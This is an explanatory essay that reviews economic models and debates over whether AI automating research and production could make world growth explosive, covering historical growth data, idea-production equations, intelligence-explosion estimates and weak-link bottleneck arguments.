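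Roodman reads the result loosely, as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could spike or plunge. He points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes that something important, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, constant growth almost never happens.

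*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits the same history with steps in the growth rate instead of a smooth acceleration. It divides the last two million years into hunting, farming and industry, each growing exponentially at its own rate. A faster mode starts out tiny and goes unnoticed until it outgrows the older one. In 2000, Hanson projected that the next mode would double the economy every two weeks. Even if doubling took two years, the economy would double twenty times in forty years, more than it did during any earlier mode. The model's weakness is that three modes provide only two transitions to extrapolate from.

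### Doubts about the ancient data

These curves rely heavily on numbers that nobody measured. A database that climate researchers use puts the uncertainty in world population at 25% either way for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates agree more closely than these ranges suggest, but mainly because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's. The income figures are even less reliable. For many dates before 1500, Roodman had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population, so average income in his series drops after the Black Death, when historians believe that European survivors became richer.

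Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined archaeological series that economists had not used, such as counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, and found that, if they show anything, they are weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, his range for b was about −0.2 to 0.5. A b of zero means exponential growth, so the data don't establish that growth accelerated before the industrial era. He concludes that a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a trend of acceleration over thousands of years.

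In the comments, Paul Christiano gave the best defence of the smooth curve. He accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use, but thought this removed only one of several pieces of evidence. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and a theory of three separate growth rates fits that period badly despite having more adjustable numbers. He also objected that the idea of sudden revolutions comes from the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects elsewhere.

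Christiano then calculated that if the economy grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same pace over the preceding ten thousand years would have expanded it about 13,000-fold. Early growth was mostly population growth, so this would imply fewer than 20,000 people on Earth in 10,000 BCE, when the usual estimate is 4 million. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point before 1700. But he conceded that this conclusion is fragile, because if the estimate for 1 CE is too low and the economy only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold expansion over the earlier period, which is quite believable without any acceleration.

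Garfinkel wasn't persuaded by the post-1500 data either. Potatoes and maize from the Americas helped Old World populations surge in those centuries, and that could happen only once. He also thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in such different ways that one equation is unlikely to describe them all. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for instance, trade raised English wages. Those wages, along with cheap coal, made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and growth began to sustain itself only after that. Christiano answered that a longer list of causes makes it harder to explain why they all changed at once. Neither was very confident by the end, and Garfinkel called the two stories comparably plausible.

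Roodman's own tests give Garfinkel some support. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to simulate output in 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier data. From 1990 onwards, growth was persistently lower than the model predicted. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so he concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

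Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, still thinks acceleration is a reasonable though ambiguous fit. If separate growth modes turn out to fit better, he would fall back on Hanson's extrapolation, which also points to a dramatic speed-up within about a century, though he grants that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. This fallback leaves explosive growth possible but doesn't establish when it would happen. Two past jumps show that growth rates can rise enormously, and that people living beforehand had no good reason to think they had seen the fastest growth possible. But those jumps are very little evidence about whether another is due this century or in the year 3000. Christiano summarized what history shows about an approaching take-off as "maybe, maybe not", which seems about right.

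### Why the acceleration stopped

Anyone who believes that growth accelerates over the long run has to explain why it isn't accelerating now. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting speed-up. If richer and larger societies have more ideas, the growth rate should have risen a great deal since then.

The usual explanation is the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries develop. For most of history, extra output led to more people. Then, as people grew richer, they began to have fewer children. One theory is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Output still pays for machines and research, but it no longer leads to rapid growth in the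 number of people who can come up with ideas.

Tom Davidson argues in his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving that growth accelerated while labour, capital and technology all grew with output. Once labour stopped growing with output, better technology and more capital could not sustain the acceleration, because each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last. His account can explain both why von Foerster's curve failed and why growth has been lower than Roodman's model predicted.

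The explanation accounts less well for how steady growth has been. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept rising at about the same pace. Roodman thinks economists have no theory of constant growth as simple as their theory of acceleration, and he can't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary pause in that acceleration.

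The demographic transition is also a reason to doubt that 2% growth will continue. Even the United Nations' high projection has population growth slowing from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. If progress depends on a growing supply of researchers, economic growth should eventually slow too. For it to accelerate again, output would have to start producing researchers in some way other than population growth, such as through AI.

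## How automating research could make growth explosive

A machine that copies researchers would be the most direct way for output to produce researchers again. Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* borrows such a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks in and two identical people walk out, with the same memories and skills. People can make as many copies as they can pay for.

Such a machine would raise output straight away, because much of the economy is organised around the limited time of people who are hard to replace. Copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, and other copies could retrain as physicists or computer scientists. The bigger effect would be to restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke, so that extra output could again pay for more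 people with ideas. Raising a child takes many years and much of the parents' own time, which money can't easily replace, whereas an economy with a Duplicator could buy another trained researcher.

Karnofsky gives an example with 100 people who each produce one unit of output a year. Every ten units are enough to make one more copy of a person, and every 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. Under these rules, output grows by about 16% in the first year, 38% in the tenth and 146% in the fifteenth. If the population stayed at 100, output would grow by 5% every year.

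In the example, each new idea raises productivity by the same percentage however many ideas people have already found, which is a generous assumption. Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that ideas may get harder to find. In that case, a growing population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

PASTA would take over the Duplicator's role. Some output would go into buying computers to run AI researchers, who would find ways to raise output further, including cheaper computers and better AI. Because an AI system is software, its owners could copy it, run the copies at different speeds and make some just for temporary jobs. Karnofsky explains that computers in 2021 hadn't created this feedback loop because they couldn't do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more cheaply. People had to do the rest, and the number of people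 grows slowly.

### The equation for producing ideas

Economists often describe the production of ideas with the equation

dA/dt = c Aᶠ Rᵐ

A is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and machinery, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a scaling constant.

The exponent m describes how much faster progress becomes when more people do research at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if m is 1, but raises it only about 1.4 times if m is ½, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent f describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If f is 1, a given team raises technology by the same percentage every year, as in Karnofsky's example. If f is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more work than the last. *The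 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) traces the equation to the semi-endogenous growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which f is below 1.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = c Rᵐ / A¹⁻ᶠ

Suppose f is below 1 and the number of researchers never changes. The top of the fraction then stays the same while the bottom rises with every new idea, so technology improves by a smaller percentage each year, and its growth rate falls towards zero. To keep the rate steady, a society has to keep adding researchers, as rich countries have done for more than a century.

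Now suppose machines can do research, while production still needs a human workforce of constant size. Output then rises in proportion to A. If society spends a constant share of output on machine researchers, R rises in proportion to A as well. Replacing R with A in the equation gives

dA/dt ∝ Aᶠ⁺ᵐ, so g ∝ Aᶠ⁺ᵐ⁻¹

Growth therefore accelerates if f + m is greater than 1, or equivalently if m / (1 − f) is greater than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which technology grows in the long run for each 1% growth in research effort. If returns are above 1, each round of ideas makes possible more research than the next round requires, and growth is hyperbolic. Growth doesn't accelerate if returns are below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows.

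Estimates of the returns vary widely between fields. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review since revised, cites an estimate of about 1/3 for the whole economy. For semiconductors the figure is about 5, because chips improved five times as fast as the research workforce grew. It would be lower if chipmakers benefited from other industries' research. The table shows what these two numbers imply for yearly growth, starting from 2% and with m set to 1.

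| | At the start | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of 1/3, constant research effort | 2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Returns of 1/3, effort rising with output | 2% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Returns of 5, constant research effort | 2% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Returns of 5, effort rising with output | 2% | 3.3% | 10% | 50% |

With returns of 1/3, machine researchers slow the decline in growth without stopping it. With returns of 5, growth in theory becomes infinite after 62.5 years, or after 125 years if m were ½. Historical data are enough to estimate only the ratio of m and f, not their separate values, so even a good estimate of the returns is not sufficient to predict when this would happen.

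### Automating production as well as research

Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving concluded that it was "plausible but far from certain" that explosive growth would begin by 2100, and that stagnation was plausible too. One of its arguments for explosive growth doesn't depend on the disputed ancient data. Economists have built many models to explain the steady growth of the last century or so. Changing these models so that machines can substitute very well for workers typically makes them predict explosive growth.

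Most of them make this prediction for an economy in which machines do both the research and the production of goods. Karnofsky says so in a footnote to the collected edition on Cold Takes, but he thinks automating research alone would be enough. Trammell and Korinek are less sure. They find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but automating research alone might not.

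Machines that could do all the work of production could also build more machines. Today, adding machines without adding workers brings less and less benefit, because somebody has to operate them. If machines could operate themselves, doubling their number would double output, and the extra output could be used to double their number again. Growth would be fast even without new ideas, provided that machines could copy themselves quickly and people reinvested enough of the output.

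Land and other natural resources would slow this down, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, and note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. In their model, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines. That share is now about two thirds, most of it wages. If machines did all the work and only land's 5% remained, technological progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% today.

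Automating research alone does much less if returns are 1/3, and it would not make growth explosive. With a growing population, the long-run rate of technological progress would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew by 1% a year, it would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

Even so, there could be a long burst of fast progress first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. After another five years at that pace, it could run 640 million. Such a workforce might invent machines that automate production too.

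If machines did both the research and the production, growth would accelerate even with far lower returns to research. Better technology would raise output directly, and the extra output would pay for more machines, which would raise output again. When land accounts for 5% of production and machines for the rest, each 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output and the research budget by 20%. Growth then accelerates if returns exceed 1/20, and the estimate of 1/3 is well above that.

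Karnofsky's claim that automated research would be enough therefore holds only if returns are higher for AI than for the economy as a whole, or if a temporary burst of research leads to automated production before it fades. The second seems quite likely if machines can learn every important task in production. Whether they can is the subject of a separate dispute about weak links.

### The software intelligence explosion

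AI research might be able to speed up without growth in the wider economy. If a new algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research effort doubles. In Ord's notation, the amount of AI labour is C × A, where C is computing power and A is now the efficiency of the software. With C constant, research effort rises in proportion to A, as it did when output paid for research, so progress again accelerates if returns are above 1.

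*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with no growth in computing power or human labour. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that returns to AI software research are high enough for this. The computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, and the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency, which implies returns above 1.

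Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher alive. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that only humans could do would eventually limit research, and if only capability improved, the same computing power would be spread over more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

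To estimate capability, he used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. For the leading systems, this time has doubled every four to seven months. He estimated returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws.

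The 49% depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement, but occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth. AI companies already report that their systems speed up their research, but each measures this differently, and Tadepalli isn't sure that any of them publishes the numbers needed to settle the question.

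Software is only one field of research, though. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers do more, and better software helps to design chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

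Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to the efficiency of the software multiplied by that of the chips. If returns are 0.6 in each field, neither could keep accelerating by itself. But because progress in either field supplies more researchers to both, the returns add up to 1.2, and growth accelerates. Returns below 1 in each field therefore don't rule out an explosion.

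Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, assuming that AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. This result held despite bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do, as long as automation spread fast enough.

Those six years start once software research is fully automated, so the result is not a forecast for 2032. It probably also depends heavily on the returns to software research, because a 5% contribution from elsewhere can't make up for software returns far below 1. Tadepalli's range for efficiency runs from less than half to more than twice the required level. The simulation shows that a very fast explosion is consistent with a standard kind of growth model and recent trends, which economists couldn't say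 in 2021, but its result is no more certain than the estimates it uses.

### Limits on research itself

The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, with an f below 1, so this is an objection only if returns turn out to be too low. Copying AI systems might raise returns. As more people have become researchers, their average ability may have fallen, which would make research look less productive than it is. An AI company could avoid this by running many copies of its best system. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that returns for the whole economy would be about 3/5 without the decline in ability, which is nearly twice the usual figure but still below 1.

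Experiments are a more serious problem for a software explosion. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and a software explosion by definition happens without any more of it. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. With more efficient algorithms, many experiments would need less computing power, but a company may have to test a method at close to the scale of its largest models to learn whether it works in them. Tadepalli's model doesn't include this bottleneck, so his 49% is too high if the bottleneck is severe. AI researchers might also run short of information about the world. Trammell and Korinek point out that progress may depend on what people learn by making and using things, and the supply of that information may grow only as fast as the economy.

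The newest objection is to the usual equation's assumption that m stays the same however many researchers there are. If m is ½, a million times as many researchers would speed up progress a thousandfold, and adding still more would always help. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps can't begin until others have finished.

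AI research has the same problem, since some of the calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but they don't necessarily make each run shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and learn from one another's results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. The current state of this technology limits how many researchers can usefully work at once, and raising the limit takes research too.

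Growth after automation then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

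This limits what we can learn from past trends. If AI software had improved more slowly than research effort grew, that would still be evidence against a software explosion. But the finding that software improved faster no longer shows that an explosion would follow, because in the past researchers were usually scarcer than ways to use them. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping.

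AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and copies can share code and experimental records. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. His main complaint is that the usual evidence for it, especially for its timing, is incomplete.

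Some economists hold a stronger version of this view, in which growth has stayed steady for a century because extra researchers add almost nothing beyond a certain number. Automation would then raise growth to a ceiling and leave it there. Estimates of the returns can't rule this out, since a low m with an f close to 1 gives the same ratio as a higher m with a lower f. Trammell and Korinek reply that the ceiling might rise as technology improves, though nobody knows how fast.

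In some models, the limit comes from incentives. A company profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it. If inventions arrived faster and faster, that period would shrink towards nothing, and investors would stop paying for research before growth became explosive. This seems to be a bigger problem for commercial research than for research funded by governments, which may have military reasons to continue.

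Ord objects specifically to the prediction that growth becomes infinite. Each time AI researchers build a better AI, they have to design, train and test it, and growth can become infinite by a certain date only if the length of this cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. A minimum cycle length would rule out such a singularity but still allow growth far faster than exponential. Suppose every cycle takes six months, and AI's efficiency doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, increases eightfold in the third, and so on. After three years, AI would be about two million times as efficient as at the start.

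## Why tasks that resist automation could slow growth

The fastest feedback loops arise when machines take over whole activities, such as all of software research or all of production. Past automation has usually covered only some tasks, and the tasks still left to people can slow down the rest.

Suppose a trip takes six hours from door to door, three of them in the air. If planes became infinitely fast, the trip would still take three hours, so the traveller's average speed would only double. Any further gain would have to come from speeding up the other parts of the trip, such as the taxi and the queue at security.

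Economists call tasks like these weak links, or bottlenecks. Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of them after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Computing has bottlenecks too. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run.

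### What free software would be worth

The usual way to write this down is

Y = (a₁Y₁ʳ + a₂Y₂ʳ + …)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output; Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete; and the a's are fixed weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an infinite amount of any single task makes total output infinite. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and output stays finite until the last task is automated.

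At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the equation becomes

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

Each task adds its own term to the total, like a delay on a journey. If machines do the first task in unlimited amounts, its term falls to zero. A task's term, as a fraction of the total, equals the share of output spent on it. Making a set of tasks free therefore multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of output previously spent on those tasks.

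Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinite free software would raise output by about 2%. Output would double if the tasks that account for half of it became free, and would rise fifty-fold if those tasks accounted for 98%. These figures assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. For other values of σ below 1, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where s is the share of output from the tasks that become free.

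| Share of output made free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 98% | 5.3 | 50 | 125,000 |

The two labelled cases come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), in which Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. Workers receive about two thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely with a computer. With that σ, even infinitely productive AI would add only about 19% to output by doing all of this work.

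That figure leaves out a gain the paper counts elsewhere, because it keeps the output of every other task fixed. People who lost their desk jobs could move to the remaining work. If they were as good at it as the people already there, they would double the labour on those tasks, and the gain would be about 48%. Retraining is slow and many would be worse at their new jobs, so the true gain is probably between the two figures.

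The case for a σ below 1 is fairly good. Most estimates of how easily machines can replace workers across the whole economy fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower still, because those estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines. Computers' share of income is also consistent with a σ below 1. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have grown.

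### Measuring past automation

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) criticized many objections to explosive growth for lacking numbers. Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, supply some by estimating how much automation contributed to American growth after 1950.

In their model, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. If machines improve smoothly, the firm switches a task to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does.

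They work with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional workers and machines. Its growth rate is

baseline + capital's share of income × gap

Productivity growth can be split into a baseline, which is people's own improvement plus everything unrelated to automation, and capital's share multiplied by the gap between how fast machines improve at their tasks and how fast people improve at theirs. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1% and a gap of at least 3.6 percentage points, and −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.2. Nearly all the growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people.

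To separate the baseline from the gap, they assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks still left to people. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. People are slow at the tasks they find hard, so a firm needs a lot of labour to get them done.

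They also needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far each was automated in various years. The estimated automated share for private business was 33% in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

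Finally, they imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. This would have removed at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023. The tasks done by machines would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the economy's costs, so improving them further would have raised productivity very little.

The 87% figure depends heavily on σ and on the measure of automation. With a σ of 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have shrunk. The measure of automation matters even more. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 and the result nearly disappears. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Their general point, that growth depended on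 machines spreading to new tasks, is quite plausible without the exact percentage.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines automate more tasks in both production and research. They set the returns to research at 1/3, the usual estimate for the whole economy. The version of their paper dated 29 March 2026 has two main simulations.

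In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether machines can eventually do everything makes almost no difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if they can, but if 3% of tasks always need a person, it falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

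The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides for a talk on 1 May 2026, Jones gave higher growth figures for this case, reaching 13% by 2040, which would make income infinite sooner. But the simulated economy starts in 2020 already growing at more than 4% a year, about twice the actual rate.

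The distant future in these simulations is sensitive to small changes. Whether growth explodes without full automation depends on a measure of feedback that works like the returns to research, with a threshold of 1. It is roughly

(people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth of output

For the first simulation this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or just under 1, and for the second it is about 2. In January, when Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, the first value was 1.4 and growth did eventually explode, after about 178 years. Growth starts slowly in both the January and revised versions, and this is the more dependable result.

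Both simulations show slow change, but the difference between them matters more for Karnofsky's thesis. A growth explosion around 2060 would be late for people who expect one within ten years, but still well within this century. But if growth is only about 3% in 2100, the economic part of his argument fails. Jones and Tonetti treat the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

Jones draws a similar conclusion in his summer 2026 essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Electrification, antibiotics and the internet didn't change America's long-run growth rate, and AI may be the latest invention needed just to maintain it. Still, he thinks it quite possible that growth will accelerate, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The journal's managing editor adds in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a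 Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that longer healthy lives might matter more than any effect on output.

Jones also warns that the dangers could come before the benefits. People must strengthen nearly all of an economy's weak links to make it much richer, but a criminal can do great harm by breaking one. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might add little to output and still help someone bring down the financial system, so the century could be turbulent even if growth is slow.

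### How fast the remaining tasks could go

The simulations depend heavily on the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti take from history. At 1.7% a year, it takes about 41 years to automate half of the tasks that people still do. To cut the share of tasks that people do from 19% to 1% within a decade, firms would have to automate about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year.

Nothing in history resembles that. But for most of history, engineers had to build a different machine for each task. If one AI system can learn almost any job, the last tasks might be automated nearly as quickly as the ones before them.

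Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this case after a talk by Jones. He notes that the data behind the historical trend end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and thinks the value of σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer among the weak links.

Physical work is the obvious difficulty for automation. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030, AI and robots will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He thinks robots' software can already learn well enough, and that robots now mostly need ordinary hardware engineering and more computing power and data.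 Energy would then limit growth more than labour.

His date of 2030 is no better established than the 1.7%. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading gradually more than twenty years after the American military's research agency held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Engineers can solve the hard part of a task long before most of the economy stops paying people to do it. Even so, a rate measured on special-purpose machines is weak evidence about general-purpose ones. Both sides could accept similar equations and still make very different predictions about this century.

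### Karnofsky's concession

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky names full automation as the weakest point of his series. He accepts that if AI could do only 99% of the work of advancing science and technology, the last 1% might slow progress dramatically. For example, AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or be able to run them but have to wait for regulators' approval. Even an AI that could do everything would have to wait for some experiments to finish. He admits he hasn't shown how to overcome all these obstacles.

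How much the last 1% matters depends on σ. If research follows the same equation as output, making 99% of it free speeds it up a hundredfold at σ = 0.5, but only about sevenfold at σ = 0.3. Either speedup would be extraordinary, but it would happen only once, and further progress in AI would add nothing until somebody dealt with the remaining 1%. Waiting times can limit the speedup even more. If clinical trials take up half the time needed to develop a drug, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the speed of development.

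Karnofsky replies that AI need not automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Together these could supply the energy and materials to make more of themselves. Jobs outside that loop, such as teaching kindergarten, could still require people without slowing it down.

This is a good reply to the argument about total output. Computing power has already grown many millionfold while American growth stayed near 2%, so total output can be a poor guide to how much a technology can do. AI systems with vast amounts of energy and machinery could transform the world even if haircuts and nursing kept measured growth fairly low. But the loop would have its own weak links, including mines, permits and repairs, which Karnofsky doesn't work through.

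Karnofsky also suggests, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, that people overestimate the distance between AI that puts large numbers of people out of work and AI that transforms the world. If so, partial automation might not last long. The weak-link argument is compatible with the claim that true PASTA would be explosive, but it makes PASTA harder to forecast, because a system that falls slightly short of full automation could have a far smaller effect.

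### What would separate the two sides

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. Both sides can expect AI to master programming and mathematics, so better AI won't settle the disagreement by itself.

The best test would be how quickly firms automate the tasks that people still do, especially physical and personal ones. If general-purpose AI removes weak links as its proponents expect, the share of those tasks automated each year should rise from about 2% to 10% or more, in hospitals and on building sites as well as in software companies. If it stays near 2% for years after AI can match people at almost all desk work, Jones and Tonetti's first simulation will look about right.

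Incomes would provide a second test. When weak links limit growth, automated tasks get cheap and more income goes to whoever does the remaining tasks. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so there are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. If machines were taking over the last essential tasks, capital's share of income would climb from its 2023 level of 42% towards 100% while growth accelerated. A rising share without faster growth would not be enough evidence of this, since owners of capital can gain at workers' expense in an ordinary economy too.

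It may take longer to get an answer from growth data, although the two simulations are already several percentage points apart by 2030. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* finds that AI is still too new, and productivity too hard to measure, to be certain whether AI has affected the wider economy at all.

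## Long-range economic projections compared with explosive growth

Growth of 2% a year would multiply the world's output by about 4 between 2026 and 2100, while growth of 30% a year would multiply it by about 270 million. Even if growth stayed at 2% until 2080 and then ran at 30% for twenty years, output would end up about 550 times its present size. Nearly all economists who publish long-range projections expect something close to a fourfold rise, and governments use such figures to estimate climate damage, pension costs and public debt.

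### How economists project growth

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combines a survey of experts with a statistical analysis of past growth. The median forecast for growth per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If growth per person ran at 2.1% until 2080 and at 30% for the last twenty years, it would average about 7.7% a year. That is five standard deviations above the median, and the chance of growth that high would be less than one in a million under a normal distribution.

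Another method relies on historical data alone. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) took output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and smoothed out fluctuations shorter than about 14 years. They then split each country's path into a global trend and the country's distance from that trend, which typically takes centuries to halve. Their central projection is that world output per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next hundred years, with a two-in-three chance that the rate falls between 1.1% and 3.0%. Growth in that range would multiply income by between 3 and 19 over the century. For the United States, the two-in-three range is 0.7% to 2.6%.

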